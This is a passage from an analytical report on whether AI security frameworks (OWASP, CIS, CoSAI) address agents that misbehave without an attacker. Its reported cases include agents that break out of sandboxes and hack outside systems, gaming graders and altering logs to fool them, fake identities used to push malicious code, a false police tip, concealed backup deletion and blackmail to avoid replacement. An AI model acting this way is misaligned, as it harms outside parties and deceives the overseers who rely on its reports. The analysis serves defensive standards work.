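Some practitioners doubt that adding controls is the right response even to ordinary failures. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an agent produces its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. Maccherone would focus on noticing failures quickly and letting the system adapt. That approach depends on honest feedback, so it would do little about the concealed deletion of the backups.

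A consortium could still have some influence over training that others carry out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped found CoSAI, so it could address standards to developers directly if those members agreed. Customers can also put pressure on suppliers whose work they cannot inspect. A company that buys software can require a SLSA level without seeing the supplier's build servers. Similarly, a company that buys access to a model could ask for evidence of how often the model conceals failures. The developer would have to produce that evidence, and the consortium would have to specify what it must show.

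### Whether the evidence of scheming is strong enough

Some sceptics think consortia would be right to leave misaligned agents out. They criticise research on scheming, which means a model covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers had reported striking conversations with signing chimpanzees, but when Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that much of the signing followed prompts from the trainers.

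Summerfield and colleagues criticized research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, using too few control conditions, lacking a precise theory, and attributing human motives to models. They recommended better experiments and didn't conclude that scheming was impossible or unimportant. But if researchers can't agree on what distinguishes scheming from role-play or a response to a confusing prompt, a standards body can't expect an auditor to fail a product for it.

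The Anthropic study that OWASP cites gave sceptics grounds for doubt. Its researchers placed models from several developers in a fictional company, and some models blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. The experiment showed that models could act this way under pressure, but it provided little evidence of how often deployed agents would.

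In September 2025, two months after the critique, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study that answers part of it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al.) measured how often models took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting task-relevant information, in more than 180 test environments. Additional training cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. This evidence is much better than a collection of anecdotes because it measures conduct, compares the same model before and after a change, and doesn't require anyone to settle what the model wanted. It also supports the argument about training, because the developer made the change that worked.

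The study doesn't settle how agents behave in ordinary use. The environments were still artificial, and the models often recognised that they were in a test, which made them less likely to act covertly. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had an outside victim, which makes it hard to dismiss misaligned conduct as something that happens only in the laboratory. But unauthorised access is not the same as deception, and the break-in alone does not establish that a model was hiding a long-term goal.

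This evidence is strong enough to justify limiting what agents can reach and checking their reports against independent logs, but too weak to support a certificate that a model has no hidden goals. A risk list needs less evidence than either, because it only has to alert people to a possibility. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks in OWASP's first list for language models were purely theoretical when it came out. OWASP published it anyway, and didn't have enough incidents to check the ranking until its third year of producing the list.

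## What the published documents say about misaligned agents

Sceptics predicted that the consortia would mention agents that misbehave without an attacker but write nearly all their requirements about intruders. The consortia's own publications settle much of this. For each one, it helps to ask whether it names misalignment that no attacker caused, defines it consistently, and attaches a security control to it, and whether an auditor could test the result.

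In 2024 the security company Trend Micro observed that accidental cases of "rogue AI" often stem from a weakness that is neither an OWASP vulnerability nor an attack technique in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OWASP has since written two entries that can cover such cases, though both repeatedly mention attackers.

### Two definitions of T7

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative published its catalogue of threats to agents in February 2025 and updated it that December. The current version, *Agentic AI* (2025), lists 17 threats, and most of their definitions involve an attacker. T7, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", is an exception because, according to the main table, it arises when agents "develop misaligned strategies without direct malicious input". OWASP also distinguishes T7 from hallucination because it attributes the behaviour to advanced reasoning and not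 just to random error.

This definition fits both versions of the missing-backups case that involve no attacker. The table mentions agents "misinterpreting goals", as the agent did when it mistook the backups for clutter, and "deceptive reasoning", which fits the agent that claimed to have compressed old archives. The sceptics would be wrong about OWASP if the catalogue ended there.

A few pages later, however, OWASP defines T7 again, this time saying the behaviours occur "when attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities or AI's tendency to bypass constraints". Read literally, this definition requires an attacker in both cases.

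OWASP then applies its threats to three sample systems, and T7 changes meaning between them. In an office assistant, an attacker's hidden instruction makes the agent email private data to the attacker while giving the user a normal summary. In a home security system, the agent puts the user's convenience ahead of security and approves suspicious access requests to avoid complaints. In a system that processes expense claims, OWASP describes the risk as the AI altering its own logic to reach a goal, but in the example an attacker exploits the agent's speed targets to get fraudulent claims approved.

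The difference affects which defenses a reader would choose. A team that learned about T7 from the office assistant example might filter incoming mail for malicious text and consider the threat dealt with, but that filter would do nothing in the misread version.

OWASP's method probably explains some of the confusion. OWASP describes threat modelling as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective", and it presents most of the risks in its sample systems as things an attacker does. It also points readers to MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method from the Cloud Security Alliance that works through an agent system's architectural layers. A team could use such a method to look for misalignment, but finding a threat does not set a requirement that an agent could fail.

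### The scenarios behind T7

None of the five short scenarios that OWASP lists under T7 mentions an attacker, so they support the first definition better than the second, though some are stronger evidence than others.

OWASP's weakest example is about a military drone that "reportedly" treated its operator's order to abort as an obstacle and took lethal action in a simulation. Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told this story at a London conference in May 2023, but soon explained that it was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. OWASP still presented it as a simulation two and a half years later.

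In another scenario, which has a firmer basis, an agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and claims to have a vision impairment. This comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The model did give a real worker that false explanation, but researchers were helping it use the website.

OWASP's insider trading scenario closely resembles a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research. GPT-4 played a trader at a fictional firm, acted on a confidential tip about a merger and then hid its reason from its manager. OWASP mentions the tip and the illegal trades but leaves out the concealment that made the experiment relevant to deception. In the remaining two scenarios, a trading agent ignores regulations to meet a profit target, and another agent manipulates its own availability targets to avoid a shutdown.

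The same catalogue contains a better example. In OWASP's account, Replit's coding agent deletes a real database and "produces false test results to hide the failure". OWASP blames poor separation between test and production systems, tools running without a sandbox, and unvalidated prompts, and it mentions no attacker. Yet it files the case under supply chain attacks, which it defines as adversaries compromising the components that go into an agent. A reader looking up T7 would find the hypothetical drone example but not the Replit case.

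### What OWASP recommends

For T7, OWASP recommends training models to refuse harmful tasks, which is mostly a job for developers. Companies that deploy agents have a larger role in the other measures, such as enforcing policy restrictions, requiring a person to confirm high-risk actions, and logging and monitoring what the agent does. OWASP also suggests looking for deception by analysing whether the agent behaves consistently, using models that verify truthfulness, and having testers try to provoke failures. It acknowledges that the threat "is at an early stage".

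An auditor could check that high-risk actions wait for confirmation and that a company runs some kind of consistency analysis. The auditor couldn't check whether an agent passes that analysis, because OWASP doesn't specify how consistent or truthful an agent has to be.

OWASP gives more detailed advice in a playbook that covers T7 and two other threats, including the deliberate manipulation of an agent's goals. The first part of the playbook's stated aim is to prevent attackers from manipulating the AI's intent. Several of its steps follow from that aim and would miss the deleted backups. For example, OWASP recommends checking that an agent's goals stay consistent and counting how often it asks to change them. The storage agent was trying to cut costs both when it started and when it deleted the backups, so a monitor that looks for changed goals would not have detected the problem.

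Other steps in the playbook would help whatever the cause. Restricting the agent's tools limits the damage, and an audit trail that nobody can alter preserves the evidence. For a separate threat, untraceable actions, OWASP calls for "AI-generated logs" to carry cryptographic signatures, which reveal any later tampering. But if the agent wrote "compressed old archives" in its log, a signature would only prove that nobody had changed the false entry since. OWASP also lists logging of tool calls, which could capture the deletion itself if the company keeps that log outside the agent's control.

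### From T7 to "rogue agents"

OWASP (2025) released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December. It is much shorter than the catalogue and probably reaches more people. None of its ten entries has the same name as T7, and the closest is ASI10, "Rogue Agents".

The launch announcement suggests that OWASP wrote ASI10 with misalignment in mind. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is the Replit agent, which the catalogue files under supply chain attacks. They also describe the updated catalogue as "synchronised" with the Top 10, but the two differ on this case.

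ASI10's definition has a different origin. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from a security company, gives it as "malicious or compromised AI agents that deviate from their intended function". SecureFlag's *Rogue Agents Vulnerability in LLM* uses the same two adjectives, which come from T13 in the older catalogue, "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems". T13 is about agents that adversaries introduce or compromise. In one of its scenarios, a rogue agent impersonates a system that approves payments. In another, a single compromised agent spreads a backdoor to the agents that read its output. The catalogue's main table separated T7's misaligned agents from T13's compromised ones, but ASI10 combines them under T13's name.

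Neither "malicious" nor "compromised" describes an agent that mistakes backups for clutter well, but the rest of the entry is broader. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, an outside compromise can start the problem, but the entry is about how the agent behaves once it has departed from its purpose. The departure could therefore also have no outside cause. PointGuard AI's list of typical patterns includes scheming and reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its assigned measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. It also includes an agent that minimises costs by deleting production backups, which needs no attacker and is very close to the missing backups in the hypothetical case.

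OWASP's own presentations define rogue agents inconsistently. In slides from January 2026, Sotiropoulos describes them first as "compromised or malicious", in a summary still marked as a release candidate, and later as "misaligned or compromised". The slides then list repeated injections, compromised components and "behavioural drift" as causes, and only the last could happen without an attacker. Another slide puts the word "deceptive" in quotation marks and cites OpenAI research on how the pressure to supply answers makes hallucinations worse. This is a reasonable caution against treating every false statement as deliberate deception, but it does not fit well with T7, which OWASP had distinguished from hallucination.

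People who have to apply ASI10 have therefore read it in different ways. Zealynx, a security firm, takes it to mean misalignment and stresses that the agent needn't be malicious. One of its examples is a support agent that gets credit for each ticket it resolves, so it closes tickets after giving partial answers. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, by contrast, describes "compromised or misaligned agents" that "act maliciously". McClellan (2026), in *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained*, defines a rogue agent as compromised, misaligned or drifting, but gives an example in which the agent's behaviour isn't misaligned. The agent finishes its work properly, the company forgets to cancel its credentials, and three weeks later an attacker steals them.

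These differences also affect research. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) assigns OWASP categories to 451 records of agent failures, averaging about two categories per record. Its rule for ASI10 covers agents that behave harmfully or deceptively outside their authorised scope, "including adversary-operated agent use". A criminal's own hacking agent can therefore get the same code as a company's agent that lied about a deletion, so counting ASI10 records would give a misleading picture of how common misalignment is. The registry presents the codes as a search index and warns against using them to estimate real-world risk.

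T7 remains mainly in ASI10's examples. These accounts omit its plain statement that the problem can arise without malicious input, the part of T7 that was most useful for telling a misaligned agent from a hijacked one.

### Controls for rogue agents

The measures that go with ASI10 are more promising than its definition because an auditor could test most of them. SecureFlag lists isolation, short-lived credentials, signed records of the agent's actions, and a fast way to shut an agent down and revoke its access. An auditor could, for example, trigger the shutdown and time how long the agent's credentials keep working.

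SecureFlag also recommends a "behavioural manifest", a signed file that lists the tools, goals and data an agent should be using. Software checks each action against the manifest before allowing it. Snyk illustrates why this goes further than ordinary permissions with a fictional agent called Indexer, which catalogues a company's documents. Indexer is supposed to read only certain approved repositories, but its account can open many more. After a misleading document changes how it interprets its task, it starts following links to other files. The permission system allows this, but a manifest that named the approved repositories would have blocked it.

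The manifest wouldn't catch everything Indexer does. Indexer also begins ranking security notices as unimportant because few people open them, so staff stop finding them. The manifest wouldn't prevent this because it would authorise Indexer to produce rankings. Snyk proposes auditing the results as a whole, for instance by regularly checking whether the security policies still turn up in searches. Indexer went wrong because of a planted document, but an agent that had learned to favour popular documents during ordinary training could do the same harm, and the same audit would find it.

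Snyk, which sells security tools, acknowledges that writing an agent's intended behaviour into a manifest is "emerging practice rather than a mature standard", and that most teams have never written such a specification for any system. An auditor today could confirm that a manifest exists and that the software enforces it, but would have no agreed basis for judging whether it describes the right behaviour. McClellan complains more broadly of the Top 10 that "reading it doesn't tell you what to deploy", although McClellan is promoting a product that fills the gap.

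Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems, has tried to turn ASI10 into automated tests. It suggests testing for excessive agency, hijacking, failures of role-based access control, and goal misalignment. The last test is evidence that tool makers can include misalignment in a test suite. But Promptfoo pairs all four tests with two techniques that attackers use to pressure a model into breaking its rules, and its three sample scenarios are attacks. An agent could resist these attacks and still delete backups in response to an ordinary request to save money.

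### Clearer definitions in research papers

Attacks and misalignment can be kept separate as causes of agent misbehaviour, and several papers on agent security do so in a sentence or two. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) has one category for adversaries who redirect an agent's goals and another for "strategic and deceptive misalignment", where an agent departs from its constraints while concealing or delaying the behaviour. *Sapien* (2026) defines rogue actions as inappropriate tool calls that diverge from what the user intended, whether they result from manipulation or arise spontaneously. In one of its examples without an attacker, an agent browsing the web failed to find what it was looking for, so it collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

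*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) goes further by connecting the distinction to a control. It specifies software that examines an agent's chosen action before it takes effect. The action may result from instructions injected by an attacker, or from what AARM calls "intent drift", in which the agent's reasoning moves away from the user's intent without any adversarial content. The software intervenes at the same point in both cases, and it can hold an action back when the divergence is ambiguous. OWASP could similarly keep separate definitions for the two causes and attach the shared controls to both.

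It would also have to agree on vocabulary with others. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), which builds on OWASP's categories, uses "intent drift" to mean something an adversary induces, and excludes non-adversarial requests from its threat model. Two specialists could each report that their product handles intent drift and mean nearly opposite things. MOSAIC, the coordinating group that OWASP belongs to, lists agreeing on shared definitions among its first tasks, and "intent drift" would be a good term to define.

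### How OWASP compares with other frameworks

Despite these problems, OWASP's agent work ranked first among the 16 frameworks compared in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), covering 65.3% of the threats considered. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the paper for Crew Scaler, a small research organisation, in response to a request for information from NIST.

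To make their list, the team wrote a long technical description of how multi-agent systems work and had a generative AI model search it for threats. The model produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them for plausibility, and the final list had 193 main items in nine categories. They then scored each framework against each item on a three-point scale.

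OWASP's 65.3% figure probably includes partial or indirect coverage, so it shouldn't be taken to mean that OWASP deals properly with two thirds of the threats. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any of the nine categories. A framework that covered 65.3% of all the items would have to cover at least that share of one or more categories, so both findings can be true only if the researchers counted coverage differently for each.

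The study is a poor guide to misalignment. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to "reason adversarially", and they kept only threats that differ from those facing a single AI system. This method would probably have excluded an agent that deletes backups on its own. None of the nine categories is about misaligned goals or agents that deceive their operators.

Some of the items nevertheless describe failures that need no attacker. In one, agents with too many tools choose the wrong tool up to half the time in some benchmarks. In another, an agent answers a simple question about revenue by combining customer and financial records, because the user had asked about customers earlier. These failures are closer to mistakes than to deception, and the descriptions often go on to explain how an attacker could exploit them.

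The category closest to misalignment is non-determinism, which includes agents whose plans diverge unpredictably. It had the lowest average score across the 16 frameworks, 1.231, which is below the 2 that Nguyen and colleagues considered the minimum a framework should reach. This gives the sceptics some support, but it is limited because a misaligned agent could still be predictable, for example by consistently hiding its failures. The scores also depend on the judgement of one small team, whose survey of the individual threats was still under way.

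Nguyen and colleagues are more persuasive when they explain why frameworks fall short. They argue that most frameworks assume that a system follows a fixed sequence of steps and that harmful inputs are identifiable. The misread and concealed versions of the missing backups example involve no harmful input.

### The CIS guide

The CIS *AI Agents Companion Guide* explains how companies can apply version 8.1 of the CIS Controls to the new risks that agents bring, rather than classifying the ways an agent can go wrong, as OWASP does. It names three kinds of risk: unauthorised actions, data leakage and unintended changes to systems. The deletion of the backups was an unintended change to a system in every version of the story.

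When CIS mentions a cause, it leaves out misalignment. CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, an overview of the guide, warns that agents can do real harm "if misconfigured or compromised". The misread version might count as misconfiguration, since someone gave the agent too much access. But an agent with sensible permissions could still file a false report, which neither word describes.

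The controls themselves are strict. CIS asks companies to:

- allow an agent to use only the tools on an approved list
- limit its privileges and check its identity and access on every tool call
- require human approval for actions with a high impact
- keep a trace of its actions that allows a full audit

It also encourages companies to check each proposed action against fixed rules before it runs. An auditor could test this directly by having an agent attempt a forbidden action and seeing whether the system blocks it. On these limits, CIS comes closer than OWASP to what the insider argument requires.

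An approved list of tools wouldn't have saved the backups, because an agent that cuts storage costs needs a tool for deleting files. Human approval would have saved them if the company had classed deleting backups as a high-impact action and the approver could see what the agent was about to do.

One threat Nguyen and colleagues list is an approval screen that replaces a technical operation with a friendly description. A manager might see "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change a production database directly. If the storage agent could write its own description, it might ask for permission to compress old archives, and the manager would probably agree. The screen should instead show the actual command and the folder it affects, taken from the system that will run the command.

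The action trace would help someone discover a false report afterwards, but CIS does not list comparing the trace with the agent's own account among the guide's main requirements. So a company could meet every item above and never notice that its agent's summaries were untrue.

### CoSAI's charter

A charter contains no controls, but it matters for future standards because it determines what a consortium may work on. CoSAI calls its scope "broad by design". It covers building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely, to reduce security risks specific to AI. Its examples include stealing a model, poisoning its training data, injecting malicious prompts and extracting private information, all of which involve someone attacking or abusing a system.

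CoSAI also lists what it does not expect to cover: misinformation, hallucinations, hateful content, bias, the generation of malware or phishing messages, and "other topics in the domain of content safety". Misalignment appears in neither list. The planted version of the missing backups is clearly in scope, because prompt injection is one of the examples. A member who wanted CoSAI to work on the misread version could argue that an agent with destructive permissions is a problem of operating AI securely.

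The false summary in the concealed version is more open to dispute. The exclusions are better read as covering harmful or unreliable content, whereas this summary hid an action from the people responsible for the system. Auditors similarly treat a bookkeeper's false entry as a control failure rather than a content problem. But an opponent could call the summary misinformation or a hallucination and argue that the exclusions apply. CoSAI has left its members to resolve this question.

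In one of its first projects, CoSAI planned to extend SLSA's records of how software was built to AI models, so that customers could find out who trained a model, whether they followed a secure and auditable process, and whether anyone had tampered with it since. This conventional security measure could expose a model that an attacker had altered, but the record would show nothing wrong if ordinary training had taught the model to hide its failures.

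A Cisco employee co-chairs CoSAI's governing board, and the company's own framework helps explain how misalignment can end up between AI security and AI safety. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability, and loss of integrity. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically and reliably and "in alignment with human values". An agent that deceives its operator seems to belong under safety.

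But when Chang and colleagues turn these definitions into a classification, the security part lists 19 attacker goals and the techniques for achieving them, and the safety part lists 25 categories of harmful content. Deleting backups to save money is neither an attacker's goal nor harmful content. They give their own framework full marks on all seven dimensions they compare, while OWASP gets full marks only for AI security. None of the seven measures whether a framework deals with agents that misbehave without an attacker, which OWASP's T7 covers more explicitly than Cisco's headings do.

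The published documents emphasize accountability and call for an agent's actions to be "transparent, auditable, and controllable". If an agent misreports its work, its actions are not transparent, whatever its motive. CoSAI could use this reasoning to treat deceptive reports as a security matter without amending its list of exclusions.

### The answers compared

OWASP names agent misalignment as a problem, so the sceptics were wrong to expect the published documents not to mention it at all. They were closer to right about requirements. The parts an auditor could test mostly restrict or record what agents do, and none sets a level of honesty that an agent must reach.

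| Document | Names misalignment without an attacker? | Defines it consistently? | Attaches a control? | Could an auditor test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP threat catalogue, T7 | Yes | No, some passages require an attacker | Yes | Partly: approvals and logs, but not deception |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents, ASI10 | Yes, mainly through examples | No, accounts differ on whether "misaligned" belongs in the definition | Yes | Partly: shutdown, isolation and logs, but not whether the intended behaviour is right |
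| CIS guide to agents | No, only unintended changes and consequences | Not applicable | Yes, limits that work whatever the cause | Yes for access and approvals, but not for honest reporting |
| CoSAI charter | No, neither included nor excluded | Not applicable | No | No |

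## Whether ordinary security controls would have stopped the agent incidents of 2026

Most of the testable requirements in the consortia's documents limit what an agent can reach. According to the insider argument, such limits work whatever the agent's reasons. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against outsiders in at least four cases where no attacker had tampered with the agents, so we can check whether ordinary controls would have been enough.

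All four cases come from testing. In three of them, the testers had asked the agents to break into something and had switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using a model for hacking. Attempting a break-in was therefore part of the task, and the misalignment was in whom the agents targeted and what they did to reach those targets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software by having each agent find and exploit a weakness in a program, inside an environment with no direct access to the internet. Many agents looked for the answers instead. They reached the internet on 8 July, guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions, and broke into parts of it between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at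 least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI classifies the behaviour as reward hacking and thinks the test itself contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they also swapped credentials.

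The agents did try to deceive, but mainly to fool automated graders. They sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to make it look as if they had solved a task honestly. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to alter the record of the agents' actions changed the logs that graders and monitors read, and that it found little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. This is useful evidence for keeping records out of an agent's reach, because these agents were trying to change them.

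Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model had caused it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An alert inside OpenAI on 19 July started a separate investigation, and a day later the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

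OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to one of these hacking tests, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after agents crashed a shared internal service by overloading it, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. SAFE would collect near misses like the May and June events.

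OpenAI had isolated the agents, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw, so setting up that barrier correctly would not have been enough. OpenAI lacked a second, independent barrier, and it had given many workloads the same credentials for the shared service. It concluded that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". OpenAI also mishandled the warnings, which is a more familiar failure. Staff investigated each alert, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that agents were communicating with each other.

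### Test machines that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden data. The agents were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the environments.

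In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, extracting credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the roughly one hour before the registry's automatic checks removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

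Anthropic says the agents never tried to hide evidence of what they had done. The package was still deceptive in the sense used here, because it posed as ordinary software to the systems that installed it.

Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. The earliest of the three dates from April, but Anthropic did not begin its search until 23 July. It found all three by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

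The missing control was a check that the test machines were offline. Anthropic says in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This case fits the insider argument best.

Anthropic also changed its assessment of the models' behaviour. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept describing the targets in their reasoning as part of a simulation. It then reran parts of the transcripts with the evidence altered. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now describes two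 kinds of misalignment in the incidents: reasoning biased towards whatever justified carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

A model's motive, or something like it, affects how well some controls work but not others. Telling an agent which systems are in scope is sensible and takes little effort, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have helped. But an instruction depends on the model's judgement, and it would have restrained Opus 4.7 better than Mythos 5. Disconnecting the machine would have restrained both. The insider argument therefore doesn't apply to rules that the model has to choose to follow.

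### Fake contributors to a software project

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, across 10 of those runs, that agents directed at real people and organisations outside the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run. Mythos 5 took the rest in nine of its 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

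In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people and left behind accounts that later agents found and used. No human had planned the campaign, but it resembled the xz backdoor of 2024, in which fake identities helped an attacker win control of a widely used project.

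The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, although it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. Scientific American reported that AISI regards the sequence as its clearest example of sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions. Anthropic judged the behaviour to be severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

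It is harder to establish what the agent believed was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for thinking that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. This evidence would have been little help to an auditor who had to establish a motive before acting, which is a point in favour of controls that don't require one.

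AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. That was much faster than in Anthropic's case, but the monitoring wasn't designed to watch agents, and AISI thinks a purpose-built system could have caught or blocked the behaviour sooner.

AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access so that it could download tools. The agent didn't break out of anything, but it used that access for something AISI hadn't anticipated. The missing control was a limit on what the agent could do online, and AISI says it already uses finer network limits in its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not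 the model behaves as expected, which is the insider argument applied to its own work.

To the maintainer, this was an ordinary attack. Reviewing strangers' code before accepting it is standard advice against human intruders, and it worked. A member of the public who suspected the code also followed standard advice by opening it in an isolated environment. Guidance written only about attackers can therefore protect people from somebody else's misaligned agent. It helps the organisation running the agent much less, because that organisation has to see its own software as a possible source of harm.

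### Visa applications on a live government site

In the fourth case, which involved no break-in, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, on tasks across a range of websites. The agent submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's real site and sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August, and reports that officials had processed none of them when the problem was discovered. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the agent filed them after practice environments failed to load.

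The agent wrote in the tip that it might have information about the case and claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched a description. Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report, adds that the police page contained no such description. The agent left the contact field empty, and the message ended up as spam.

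Nobody had planted an instruction to do this. The tip counts as deceptive behaviour if inventing a witness helped the agent complete its task, which seems likely but isn't certain. The agent may have been acting like a person who types nonsense into a form they think is for practice. Either way, the message would have misled a detective who read it.

Anthropic found the activity in late September while rechecking test results, about four months after the first application. The public learned of it from a New York Times report, quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). The White House then demanded that such incidents be reported, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026).

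Anthropic had forbidden the agent to open accounts or make purchases. Press accounts don't make clear whether the rules also covered submitting forms, but no technical barrier stopped the agent from submitting them. Simple controls would have helped, such as halting the test when the practice site failed to load or limiting the agent to a list of approved sites that included no government sites.

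### How many cases correct isolation would have prevented

| Case | Deception | Who noticed, and when | Missing or failed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Attempts to fool automated graders | Hugging Face, within days | A second barrier, separate credentials, a firmer response to alerts |
| Anthropic's evaluations | A disguised software package, but nothing hidden from Anthropic | Anthropic, after about three months for the earliest case in its July account | A check that test machines were offline |
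| AISI's evaluation | Fake identities and edited posts | AISI, after three days | Limits on online actions, live monitoring |
| Visa applications | Probably, in the false police tip | Anthropic, after about four months | A list of approved sites, a halt when practice sites failed |

No attacker caused any of the four incidents. Correct isolation and permissions would have prevented three of them, and probably the fourth. Anthropic's evaluations are the simplest case, because the machines should have been offline and weren't. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with AISI's test, where the access was intentional. AISI could have let agents download tools without letting them post or send messages, though that would have made the test somewhat less realistic. In the visa case, Anthropic could have restricted the agent to practice sites.

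The Hugging Face break-in is the one incident that ordinary controls might or might not have stopped. Completely disconnecting the affected research environment would have worked, and OpenAI's first response was to deny it all outbound network access. But the agents in that test needed software packages, and they got out through the service that supplied the packages. Preventing the break-in while keeping the service would have taken several ordinary controls at once, or a decision to stop in June.

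These judgements benefit from hindsight, whereas people writing a standard have to choose its controls before an incident happens. The limits in the CIS guide would have worked fairly well, but its rule on human approval would have caught the fake contributors only if AISI had classed posting on a public software project as high-impact. AISI's account suggests that it would not have done so, because it never expected agents to use their internet access against real people.

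Both developers also tested safeguards that go beyond ordinary access control. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and harness of its commercial products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that the hacking filter on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. These results are encouraging, but each company tested its own products after the incidents. The results also provide little evidence about agents doing office work, since a filter designed to detect hacking would not flag a visa form.

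### Harm through permitted actions

Isolation keeps an agent away from things it shouldn't touch, but it helps less when the agent can do damage with access it needs. An action is permitted, as the term is used here, if the agent's access allows it and people routinely do the same thing without breaking into anything.

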